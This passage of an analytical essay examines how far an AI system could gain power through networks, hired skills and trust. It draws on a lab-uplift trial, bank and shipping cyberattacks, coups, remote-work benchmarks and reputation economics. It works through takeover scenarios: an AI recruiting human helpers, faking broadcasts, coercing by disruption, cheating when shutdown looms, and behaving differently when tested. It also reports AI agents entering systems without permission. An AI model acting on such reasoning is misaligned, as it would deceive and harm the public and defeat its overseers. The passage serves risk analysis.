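A more direct test is to give people a physical task and see whether a model helps them do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that together represented a complex virology procedure. Seventy-six could use the internet, including videos, but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

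The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with access to models completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without.

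So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8 per cent of participants would complete the core sequence without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models could therefore have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely, though the analysis gave an 86 per cent chance that they helped at all. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, so models may have helped people get further even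 when they did not finish.

Both the group with models and the group without them named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do a task may convey this kind of skill better than text does. During the trial, people with models came to rate them as less helpful, while people without them grew more convinced that models would have been useful. Those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and 40 per cent of the group with models never uploaded a picture to one.

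One result counts against the situated view. Researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the people without models managed it without one. They had videos, the right equipment and as many attempts as they wanted. The builders of the TEA laser also had the equipment and could try repeatedly, but they had no video of a working laser, and even the experts didn't understand it well. The trial used established techniques from a field in which, according to Collins and Thorne, scientists hardly disagree about procedures. Such skills are probably the easiest to learn from recordings, though the low completion rate shows that a settled procedure can still be very hard for beginners.

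The trial shows that mid-2025 models did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, and that their average benefit was probably modest. It provides little evidence about experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Nor does it show the most that later models, which may be more accurate, or novices who are better at using them could achieve. But the trial also made the work easier than it would be elsewhere, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the procedure into separate tasks.

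### Having a skill and directing people who have it

The novices in the trial had to do the work themselves with only a model to guide them, which is much harder than asking a competent technician for a result. But someone in charge of competent people still has to know what to ask for, how much skill the job needs, whom to believe and whether the work is good.

Interactional expertise would cover much of this. A model that talks like an engineer can agree on a specification with one and follow her explanation of a delay. Whether it can judge her work depends on the job. Anyone can see that a laser produces no beam without knowing how to build one, and an agent at the bottling plant could compare the mechanic's warnings with later breakdowns. Checking his work would be harder if a mistake took ten years to appear.

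Estimating how much skill a job needs seems to be harder. Wigner knew the theory as well as anyone and still thought Los Alamos would have an easy task. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed about the laboratory trial made a similar mistake, predicting that 12 per cent would complete the core sequence without models and 27 per cent with them. Published accounts of successful work may encourage such optimism, because they leave out most of the failed attempts. An AI that had learned mainly from these accounts might hire too few people at first, but it could correct this if it had the money and time.

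Choosing between experts who disagree depends partly on the conversations that Collins and Thorne describe. An agent inside a company could read many of these conversations, but an outsider who hasn't read them might hire someone who wrote a well-written fringe paper.

An AI system therefore seldom needs a craft skill itself if skilled people are willing to work for it and it can check their results. If they refuse, how easily it can replace them depends on how many others have the skill. The owner of the bottling plant could replace one mechanic within weeks. A project whose only experienced team walked out would be left with the documents and would have to relearn, by trial and error, much of what the team knew.

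## How far finance, freight and government can be reached through networks

An AI system that needs skilled people has to hire them, pay them and get materials to them. Companies now arrange most of this through computer networks, which is a large part of the appeal of the text-and-networks view. But people who say that an AI could "reach" a bank, a port or a ministry through a network may mean any of four things:

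- Seeing: it can read what a system contains, such as balances, cargo lists or payment files.
- Instructing: it can send an order that the system accepts as valid.
- Execution: machines or people carry the order out.
- Keeping: the result lasts after people notice it and try to reverse it.

An agent at the bottling plant might see on a supplier's website that a million bottles are in stock, and order them. The bottles won't arrive if the supplier's credit department rejects the order or if protesters turn the lorry back at the gate. If the agent ordered them without the owner's permission, the owner may be able to send them back.

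### Money as messages between ledgers

Most money consists of entries in bank ledgers. When the plant's owner pays a supplier $10,000, his bank subtracts the sum from his account and the supplier's bank adds it to hers. The two banks then settle up, often through accounts they both hold at the central bank. They exchange only messages, each a request for another institution to change its own ledger.

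A payment abroad often involves more ledgers than a domestic one, because the two banks may not hold accounts with each other. They then go through correspondent banks, which hold accounts for other banks. SWIFT, a cooperative owned by its member institutions, carries many of the payment messages but does not hold the money.

Banks can stop a payment at several points. They check a customer's identity when the account is opened, and later compare payments with sanctions lists and look for unusual patterns. Once a payment has gone out, the sender's bank can ask for a recall, but the receiving bank often needs its customer's consent or a court order before it returns the money. A freeze stops the recipient from moving the money while somebody decides who owns it. Neither a recall nor a freeze helps much if the recipient has already withdrawn the money in cash.

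Cryptocurrency replaces the banks' separate ledgers with one ledger that many computers maintain together. Whoever has the secret key to an address can move the coins held there, and no bank can recall them, so giving the instruction is almost the same as making the payment. However, anyone can read the ledger, and regulated exchanges check people's identities when they trade coins for ordinary money. Companies that issue coins tied to the dollar can also freeze them.

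Thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that about 69 per cent of the money was still traceable, 28 per cent could no longer be traced and less than 4 per cent had been frozen. Stolen money is therefore easier to keep in cryptocurrency than in a bank account, though large sums remain hard to spend openly.

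### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

The 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank shows that valid-looking messages can move money without the owner's consent. On Thursday 4 February, intruders in the bank's computer systems used its access to SWIFT to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York orders to pay out dollars from the bank's account there. Asia Times (2019) counts more than three dozen fraudulent requests, and Fortune (2016) puts their total at $951 million. SunStar, citing documents from a later lawsuit, gives 70 orders worth $1.94 billion. These higher figures may count many orders twice, since the New York Fed rejected a first batch for formatting errors and the thieves sent it again, as Reuters reported in 2016.

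| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Requested | $951 million, or $1.94 billion by the higher count |
| Paid out by the New York Fed | $101 million |
| Sent to Sri Lanka, and later returned | $20 million |
| Sent to the Philippines | $81 million |
| Recovered from the Philippines | About $14.6 million |
| Still missing | About $66 million |

So the thieves and their helpers kept about 7 per cent of the $951 million. They easily sent orders to the New York Fed, but it did not carry out most of them.

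Luck had a lot to do with this. The orders for the Philippines named a branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) on Jupiter Street in Manila. According to Reuters, "Jupiter" was also part of the name of a shipping company under American sanctions, so the New York Fed's software flagged the payments. Staff then looked at the orders more closely and found other reasons for suspicion.

The payment to Sri Lanka failed later in the process. It was for the Shalika Foundation, which had opened its account in Colombo on 28 January and received almost $20 million six days later, according to Associated Press' *6 Sri Lankans banned from leaving after Bangladesh bank hack* (2016). The Business Standard's *Five years into reserve heist* attributes the failure to the thieves' misspelling of "Foundation". Bank staff also had to act on their doubts. In 2025 Bangladesh Bank gave awards to officials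 of Sri Lanka's Pan Asia Banking Corporation for preventing the transfer, according to Ada Derana's *Bangladesh Bank honours Sri Lankan bankers for foiling 2016 cyber heist* (2025).

A language model would not have misspelt "Foundation", and one that checked the sanctions lists might have chosen a branch on another street. Such accidental safeguards are therefore likely to be weaker against an AI. An AI would have found it harder to disguise how unusual a $20 million transfer was for a new account at a small bank.

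In the Philippines, $81 million reached accounts at RCBC. The accounts had been open under false names since the previous May, so the identity checks had failed long before the theft. The timing also helped the thieves. Friday is part of the weekend in Bangladesh, and because of a faulty printer, staff didn't see that day's SWIFT messages. They tried to telephone New York on Saturday and Sunday, but nobody was available, according to Financial Advisor. On Monday they got SWIFT working again and sent orders to stop the payments, but it was a holiday in the Philippines. By the time RCBC received the message on Tuesday, its Jupiter Street branch had processed withdrawals of about $58 million.

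Fortune reported that about $30 million went in cash to a man who arranged gambling trips for wealthy players, and the rest went to two casinos. Philippine money laundering law did not yet cover casinos. An AI could have learned this from published law, but somebody still had to collect the cash, and somebody at the bank had to release it. In 2019 a Manila court found the manager of the bank's Jupiter Street branch guilty of money laundering.

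Efforts to recover the money have lasted more than ten years. The Philippine central bank fined RCBC a billion pesos, its largest penalty until then, and Bangladesh Bank sued RCBC in the United States in 2019. RCBC called the suit baseless, according to The Express Tribune. Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist* reports that a Dhaka court has ordered the confiscation of $81 million at RCBC, but the order does not by itself transfer money held in the Philippines. In November 2026 the Bangladeshi police missed the deadline for their investigation report for the hundredth time, according to bdnews24.com (2026).

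The case partly supports both sides. The thieves used only messages to move $101 million out of one of the best-protected institutions in the world. To keep most of it, they needed accounts prepared months earlier, people in Manila and a gap in the law. American prosecutors have since charged a North Korean programmer over the theft, so the thieves probably also had a state's protection. An AI could try to recruit helpers like those in Manila, but any of them might take the money or talk to the police.

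### Agents that pay with permission

An AI agent can spend money without stealing it if its owner gives permission. Payment firms began to build services for this in 2025. Visa and Mastercard announced ways to give an agent a token in place of a card number, with limits on how it could use the token. Google's Agent Payments Protocol relied on digitally signed permissions. A buyer could approve specific goods at a specific price, or approve in advance any purchase that met certain conditions, such as concert tickets below $100. The signature gave the shop and the bank a record of what the buyer had allowed.

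Under these arrangements, the account belongs to a person or company that has passed an identity check. The bank carries out the agent's orders, but the owner can cancel the agent's permission. x402, a system from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, instead lets a program pay a website directly in dollar-linked coins. An agent that controls its own wallet could use such a system without a bank account, and nobody would have to know who was behind the agent.

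The law usually holds a person responsible for what an AI does, because an AI has no legal personality and so cannot owe a debt. In most American states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows software to form a contract even if no human reviewed it. An owner whose AI agent orders a million bottles in error may therefore have to pay for them, unless the supplier should have realised that the order was a mistake.

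Liability for a payment depends on whether it was authorised. American law limits what a consumer loses when a thief uses her bank card. The limit generally does not apply to payments made by someone she gave the card to, until she tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. It is less clear how the rule applies to software that exceeds its instructions, since the rule refers to a person. For large transfers between businesses, a bank can often treat an order as binding on its customer if the order passed an agreed security check, the check was commercially reasonable and the bank acted in good faith.

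A company that deploys an agent is also likely to be held responsible for what the agent tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The model's developer is harder to hold liable. The European Union's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. However, they compensate only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a buyer could not use them to recover the cost of a bad purchase.

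Liability limits an agent's financial power because an owner who has to pay for its mistakes will probably set spending limits and read the statements, at least until the agent has been reliable for so long that he stops bothering. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law could allow software to control a company with no human members. If courts accepted this, an agent could own property through such a company, but a bank would still ask who controlled the company before opening an account.

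### A shipping company without its computers

Freight depends on messages as much as banking does, but the goods still have to be physically moved. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Andy Greenberg, 2018) describes what happened when Maersk, a Danish company with nearly a fifth of the world's container shipping capacity, lost most of its computers. NotPetya was malicious software that the American and British governments attribute to the Russian military. On 27 June 2017 it spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and made their data unreadable. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the data.

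Maersk's ships kept sailing because NotPetya did not infect their onboard computers. But 17 of the company's 76 terminals were disrupted, because the software staff used to see what each ship carried no longer worked. Cranes stood still, and lorries queued for miles outside a terminal in New Jersey because the gate could not process them. Customers could not book new shipments on the company's website.

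Maersk's staff went back to working by hand, taking bookings through WhatsApp and personal e-mail accounts and tracking containers in spreadsheets and on paper. The company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that the volume of goods had fallen by only about 20 per cent while the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. He gave the staff much of the credit. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

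Maersk's recovery from the NotPetya attack nearly failed for lack of the directory that determined what each user could do on the network. About 150 machines held copies and continually synchronized with one another, so Maersk had not planned for losing them all at once. The attack wiped every one except a machine in Ghana, which a power cut had already taken offline. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, and none of the staff there had a British visa, so one of them flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London.

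The power cut, like the misspelt "Foundation", was an accident, and nobody should rely on such accidents. The manual work is better evidence of resilience, because it drew on what staff knew about their customers and ports. Someone who has dealt with the same exporter for ten years can guess what is in his containers without a database. This protection may weaken as companies automate. A terminal where machines move the containers has fewer people who could take over, and those who remain have less practice at working by hand.

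NotPetya stopped containers from moving but could not control where they went. Drug traffickers at the port of Antwerp did control where some containers went, on a small scale, between about 2011 and 2013. Hackers helped them find out where particular containers were and how to have them released, and the traffickers sent their own drivers to collect the containers before the owners arrived. Instructions sent through the network got the lorries through the gate, but the traffickers still needed drivers they could trust. The owners also noticed that whole containers were missing, which led the police to the scheme.

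The same contrast exists in electricity supply, where commands sent over a network can take effect at once but workers on site can reverse them. In December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by remotely opening circuit breakers. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within a few hours.

### Who can stop a government payment

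The US Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes nearly 90 per cent of federal payments, more than $5 trillion a year. Other agencies decide whom to pay and certify the amounts. Anyone who controlled the bureau's systems could in principle withhold the payments it makes, including those to pensioners and contractors.

In January 2025, the new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office associated with Elon Musk, sought access to these systems. David Lebryk, the senior career official at the Treasury, resisted and then left his post. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent approved access for staff connected to DOGE, and the Treasury told Congress that they could read the data but not change it. The political dispute came to centre on the difference between seeing data and giving the systems instructions.

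The dispute also showed how easily permission to read a system can become permission to change it. Court filings revealed that one of the staff, Marko Elez, had briefly received permission to change a payment database as well as read it. Officials called this a mistake, withdrew the permission and said they had found no sign that he had used it. To change payments without causing errors, he would still have had to understand software that was partly decades old.

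Nineteen states sued, and a federal judge temporarily barred political appointees from the Treasury's payment systems. Another judge later relaxed the restrictions after the Treasury described how it would vet and train the people involved. Meanwhile, career Treasury staff, on instructions from their superiors, had set up a process to pick out certain foreign aid payments so the State Department could review them before they went out.

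DOGE's access came from the president's authority. Its staff received accounts and laptops because the Treasury secretary approved it, and they lost access when a court ordered it. An intruder with the same passwords would have seen the same data, but the people who run the bureau would have tried to lock it out. An AI that the Treasury installed to check payments for fraud would be more like DOGE than the intruder. It could hold up payments for months under rules officials had approved, and those officials might not examine each case.

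### Soldiers who expect each other to obey

A government also depends on the obedience of armed people, which no ledger records. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed participants in several of those in Ghana. In *Seizing Power* (2014), he argues that a coup is mainly a coordination problem within the armed forces. Most officers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. An officer may support plotters he dislikes because he thinks they have already won.

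Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, which Singh calls "making a fact". Having more tanks than the government matters less if nobody expects the tanks to fire. Generals can make success look inevitable by calling meetings and using their authority over their subordinates. Lower-ranking officers have often seized a radio station, because every unit hears the same broadcast at once and knows that the others have heard it too.

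Networks matter more in Singh's account of coups than in the popular picture. If expectations decide the outcome, an AI that could fake a general's voice or take over a broadcaster might affect it without commanding any soldiers. But officers can check what they hear by telephoning people they know, visiting the next barracks or looking out of the window. The president can also use the network. During the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, plotters made the state broadcaster read out their statement. President Erdoğan then appeared on a private channel by video call and asked people to go into the streets, and the coup collapsed within a day.

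A false message can confuse an army for some hours, but the sender needs real supporters by the time the officers have checked it. A human leader with AI help could already have such supporters, and AI that did the soldiers' jobs would remove the need to persuade them, as *AI-enabled coups* warns.

### Disruption and command

In 2026, AI agents entered several outside organisations' systems without permission, so it is no longer safe to assume that an AI can see or instruct only the systems that people have opened to it. What it could do from there depends largely on whether it wanted to disrupt an organisation or to command it. The cases in this table differ most in the last column:

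| Case | See | Instruct | Carried out | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | Yes | Yes | About a tenth of the money requested | About $66 million, with human helpers |
| Maersk, 2017 | Not needed | Only to make data unreadable | Yes | About ten days |
| Antwerp containers | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the traffickers' drivers | Until owners and police noticed |
| Ukrainian power supply, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A few hours |
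| DOGE at the Treasury, 2025 | Yes | Through officials | Yes, for some foreign aid payments | As far as courts allowed |

An attacker can disrupt an organization with little local knowledge and no cooperation from the people in it. The makers of the NotPetya malware did not have to know where Maersk's containers were going, or even that it would hit Maersk. Taking command of an organization requires much more local knowledge, just as diverting pension payments unnoticed requires more than stopping them. It also requires people to keep carrying out orders for as long as the result matters, even after they have had time to ask where the orders came from.

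Attackers who disrupt a company's computers can use threats to make it do what they want, at least briefly. In May 2021, the American company Colonial Pipeline shut down a major fuel pipeline after criminals attacked its computers, and paid them 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million. A month later, the Justice Department recovered most of the coins. To govern by such threats, an AI would need to be able to repeat the harm, convince people that obeying would prevent it, and survive their attempts to find and remove it. Each attack would also give its victims a reason to keep offline copies of their data and practise working by hand.

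This is a serious objection to the strongest form of the text-and-networks view, but it gives little reason to worry less about disruption. Maersk lost money during its ten days without computers, but losing electricity, payments and freight together for that long could kill many people. People who repair one system usually rely on the others. The engineers who closed the Ukrainian breakers needed fuel for their vans, and Maersk's courier needed a working airline.

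### How much paid work an agent can do remotely

Most people who get things done through a network have permission because it is their job. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman (2020) estimated that 37 per cent of American jobs, accounting for 46 per cent of wages, could be done remotely. They used surveys of what people do in nearly a thousand occupations, and ruled out any occupation in which, for example, most people work outdoors every day or operating vehicles is very important. The share of jobs was lower in poorer countries.

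The estimate that 37 per cent of jobs can be done from home is about people, many of whom already know their colleagues and their employer's business. It does not show that an AI could do those jobs. But an AI could still affect the other 63 per cent by giving instructions, as a manager at home can to people in a warehouse.

The Remote Labor Index tests how much paid remote work AI agents can complete. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had done for money on Upwork, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* puts their total value at $143,991. Half the projects took a person more than 11.5 hours. Each agent gets the client's brief and files, and human experts judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

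When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The leaderboard of 10 November, as reported in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), shows another large rise:

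| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| Google's Gemini Argon | 17.1% |

The best score has doubled about four times in a little over a year, but it cannot keep that pace for long, since two more doublings would take it past 100 per cent. The leading result also depends on a single model, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the day before. Still, one can no longer argue, as one could a year ago, that agents can do hardly any professional work remotely.

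In the July results, agents did no worse on projects that would take a person longer. They quickly finished some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. They also struggled with projects in which many files have to be consistent, such as views of the same house from different sides.

Agents were also poor judges of such work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched those of people. It then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the three-dimensional model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge had to open the model to see this. An AI that hired other AIs to do remote work could be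 cheated in the same way, unless it could use the software well enough to check.

Agents do worse at work inside an organisation than at freelance work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. This test and the freelance one set different tasks and standards, so their results are hard to compare. But one reason for the gap may be that a freelance brief, like a coding benchmark, contains most of what an outsider needs to do the job.

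The Remote Labor Index also leaves out physical work, projects whose success takes months to judge, and projects that require direct contact with the client. Nor does it test whether an agent can win work, because the client has already chosen a freelancer, agreed a price and sent the files before the agent receives a brief. For a newcomer to Upwork with no reviews, getting a first job may be harder than doing the work.

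## Trust and reputation as sources of power

Trust, in the sense used here, is a willingness to depend on someone who could do you harm. A client who hires a freelancer with no reviews takes this risk with a stranger. People with power constantly depend on others taking such risks. The owner of a bottling plant lets his manager sign cheques, and a colonel obeys a general's orders by telephone, and neither checks everything first.

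An AI system that could read enough of a town's e-mail might learn more about who trusts whom there than any resident knows. It might find that residents believe one retired hydrologist and nobody from the bottling company. Knowing this would help the system decide whom to approach, but would not make the residents trust it any more, because trust is a decision that people make about a particular party and can take back.

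### Relationships as a resource

Social capital means the resources a person can draw on through relationships, reputation and membership of groups. The American sociologist James Coleman gave the term much of its present meaning in 1988. He argued that social capital exists in the relations between people, not in the people themselves, so nobody can take it elsewhere or copy it from a file. In New York's wholesale diamond trade, one of his examples, a merchant would let another examine a bag of stones in private with no formal insurance, though the stones might be worth many thousands of dollars. The merchants belonged to one Jewish community in Brooklyn, often married into one another's families and went to the same synagogues. A merchant who swapped a stone would have lost his family and community as well as his customers.

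Coleman called this feature closure, meaning that the people who deal with someone also know one another. Mark Granovetter, another American sociologist, had earlier shown that looser connections help people find jobs. He asked men in a Boston suburb who had found a job through a contact how often they saw that person at the time. Only 17 per cent had seen the contact often, while 56 per cent had done so occasionally and 28 per cent rarely. Close friends tend to know the same things, so news of a vacancy usually comes from an acquaintance. In later work Granovetter argued that people prefer to deal with someone they have dealt with before, or whom a person they trust has dealt with. He added that this trust gives a dishonest partner a better chance to cheat.

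A popular chatbot talks with more people than any person ever has, but most of them don't know one another, and it doesn't normally pass on what one user tells it to another. It therefore lacks most of the closure that protected the diamond merchants. An agent working inside a company is better placed, because its colleagues talk to one another about how well it works.

### News of cheating among the Maghribi traders

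The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century, had to trust people they could not watch. A merchant in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could disappear with them, lie about the price or neglect the sale. The economic historian Avner Greif argues in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993) that a "coalition" of traders solved the problem by sharing news. An agent who cheated one merchant could expect to lose business with the others.

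The evidence comes largely from letters that survived in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, retells the story of Abūn ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader accused of embezzling another Maghribi's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped using him as an agent. Abūn complained to a former business partner that the man was ashamed to receive his letters. A historian whom Greif quotes concludes that Abūn cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network.

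A boycott like this works only if merchants the agent didn't cheat also join, even though finding a new agent takes time and money. They have some reason to join, because an agent whom most people already shun has less business to lose and is more likely to cheat again.

Historians disagree about how much the traders relied on reputation. *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, a critique by Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, finds no example that proves a coalition existed. It argues that some traders formed a web of trusted associates without a clear membership, and that they also went to court, much as European merchants did. Greif replies that he never denied they used courts, but that the cases his critics cite include only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. Neither side doubts that reputation mattered. An AI agent that traded on its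 own account would have the support of neither reputation nor courts, because it belongs to no community that could shame it and has no legal personality, so it could not be sued.

### When honest dealing pays

Game theory gives a simple condition for when two parties who deal repeatedly can afford to be honest. In each round, either party can deal honestly or cheat. The condition uses four quantities:

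- T, the temptation, is what a party gains by cheating an honest partner.
- R is the reward each gets when both are honest.
- P is what each gets when both cheat.
- w is the weight on the future, between 0 and 1: how much a gain in the next round is worth compared with the same gain now.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Suppose each party deals honestly until the other cheats, and from then on always cheats in return. This is a permanent-punishment strategy. Honesty is then worth R in every round, and cheating is worth T once and P for ever after:

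Honest: R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w)

Cheating: T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP/(1 − w)

Honesty is at least as good as cheating if:

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At that weight, both choices are worth 6. At a weight of 0.8, honesty is worth 15 and cheating is worth 9.

The condition does not guarantee honest dealing, because two parties who start out expecting to be cheated can go on cheating each other indefinitely. It also depends on each party finding out about every act of cheating, which Greif's traders used letters to do.

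### New names, copies and the off switch

The weight on the future, w, depends on patience and on the chance of another round. If an agent values the next round at 0.95 of this one but there is an even chance that its operator will switch it off first, w is only 0.475, and the agent gains more by cheating. Honesty is even harder to sustain if both sides know which round will be the last. Neither has anything to lose by cheating in that round, so neither expects honesty in it. This removes the reason for honesty in the round before, and so on back to the first.

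A party that can change its name escapes the punishment. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues point out in *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006) that sellers with bad ratings can easily start again, so buyers have to put all newcomers at some disadvantage. Suppose starting again costs F, either as a fee or in lower prices, and a returning cheat then does as well as anybody else. He gains T − R by cheating now and pays F one round later, so honesty pays only if wF is at least T − R. In the example, with w at 0.9, F has to be at least 2.2, or almost three quarters of what an honest deal earns, and honest newcomers have to pay it too.

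Suppose a hundred copies of one model each serve a different customer, each copy cares about what the others earn, and all the customers leave if any copy cheats. Cheating one customer would gain 2 but put all hundred relationships at risk, so it is worthwhile only if w is below about 0.01. If all the copies cheat in the same round, however, the gain also grows a hundredfold, and the threshold returns to 0.5. Customers could deal with such a system for years without trouble and then all lose their money on the same day. If they can't tell that the copies belong together, they also lose the protection against small frauds.

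An agent could remedy some of this by posting a bond, a sum that an independent party holds and pays out to anyone the agent cheats. With no future dealings, the bond in the example has to be at least 2 if the victim always finds out he was cheated, and at least 8 if he finds out one time in four. The agent would need somebody else to put up the money and somebody to judge the claims.

Relying on a guarantor is simpler. Resnick and colleagues note that firms such as Dell came to the internet with reputations earned elsewhere. An agent can similarly borrow its owner's reputation. A supplier who ships bottles on an agent's order usually trusts the company behind the agent, which expects to stay in business. The company can withdraw its backing at any time.

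A long record of honest dealing is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it seems. If a much bigger fraud becomes possible and T rises from 5 to 50, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 47/49, or about 0.96. A party with a weight of 0.9 would be honest in a thousand small deals and cheat in the large one. An AI developer can also replace the model behind a familiar name overnight, and the record then belongs to a different model from the one in use.

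In one respect, though, an AI could be easier to trust than a person. A cautious buyer could test many copies of a model in situations that tempt it to misbehave, which an employer cannot do with a job applicant. The results would be informative only if the model behaved the same way when nobody was testing it.

### What a good record is worth on eBay

Resnick and colleagues measured what a reputation built entirely online was worth. One of them, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a rating above 2,000, with a single negative comment. He paired similar lots, then sold one from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new identities with no history. The cards, packing and e-mail replies were equally good in both cases, but buyers could not tell that the seller was the same man.

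Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay about 8 per cent more to the established seller. He sold 63 per cent of his lots, compared with 56 per cent for the new identities. The size of the gap is uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval just includes zero. The researchers then gave some of the new identities one or two negative comments, ran 35 more pairs and found no effect on what buyers would pay.

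An AI selling postcards could easily afford an 8 per cent penalty, and within twelve weeks the new identities had each collected several favourable ratings. But few people would send a new seller $20 million for an 8 per cent discount. Most of the eBay lots started at around $10, so a buyer cheated by a new seller would lose little. Buyers also relied on eBay, which kept the ratings and could pursue fraud.

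### Two years of useful work

A stranger can also earn trust through work. Many Linux systems include xz, a small program for compressing data, which Lasse Collin had maintained for years as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a first minor improvement. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, traces what followed.

Tan sent further useful contributions over the next months. Collin wrote that he had little time and long-term mental health problems, while people nobody knew, who were probably invented, complained on the mailing list that he was too slow. In June 2022 Collin called Tan "practically a co-maintainer already", and by the end of that year, 14 months after the first contribution, Tan could change the program directly, without approval (The Intercept, 2024). In February 2024 Tan abused this position to add malicious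 code. An engineer noticed something wrong about five weeks later, and Tan lost all standing within a day or two.

Nobody has publicly established who Tan was. As far as anyone knows, Tan never met Collin and earned his trust entirely through code and messages. This is strong evidence that text alone can win trust with real consequences, at least in a community that already works through text and judges people by their code. However, the trust covered only one program, came mainly from one overworked man, and was of no use to Tan once people knew what had happened. The case also fits Granovetter's warning and the arithmetic above, since two years of honest work showed that Tan was competent but didn't reveal the purpose of the work.

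Two years of dull unpaid work impresses people partly because a person's time is scarce. The same work would show much less commitment from software that could do it in an afternoon, so communities that judge newcomers by effort may have to judge them by something else. Some people are already careful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test it ran that year in which a human maintainer refused an AI agent's code.

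### Attachment to GPT-4o

Some people become attached to a model that has done nothing to join their community. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend or a partner. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology.

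The protests supplied some of the closure that a chatbot's users normally lack, because people who had each been talking to GPT-4o alone found one another online and complained together. Their complaints changed a large company's decision about which model to run. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o organised the protests, so they are better evidence that people will act on a model's behalf than that a model could direct them. Taking part also required little, at most some time and a cancelled subscription.

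OpenAI still had the final say, and it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when it said that only about 0.1 per cent of users chose the model each day. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI did not give way. Among several hundred million users, 0.1 per cent is a few hundred thousand people, which would be a large following for most politicians. A company might find it harder to remove a model with tens of millions of devoted users.

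### Changing minds

An AI could try to win followers by argument instead of waiting for them to become attached to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of leading models and several groups of people in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unpolitical.

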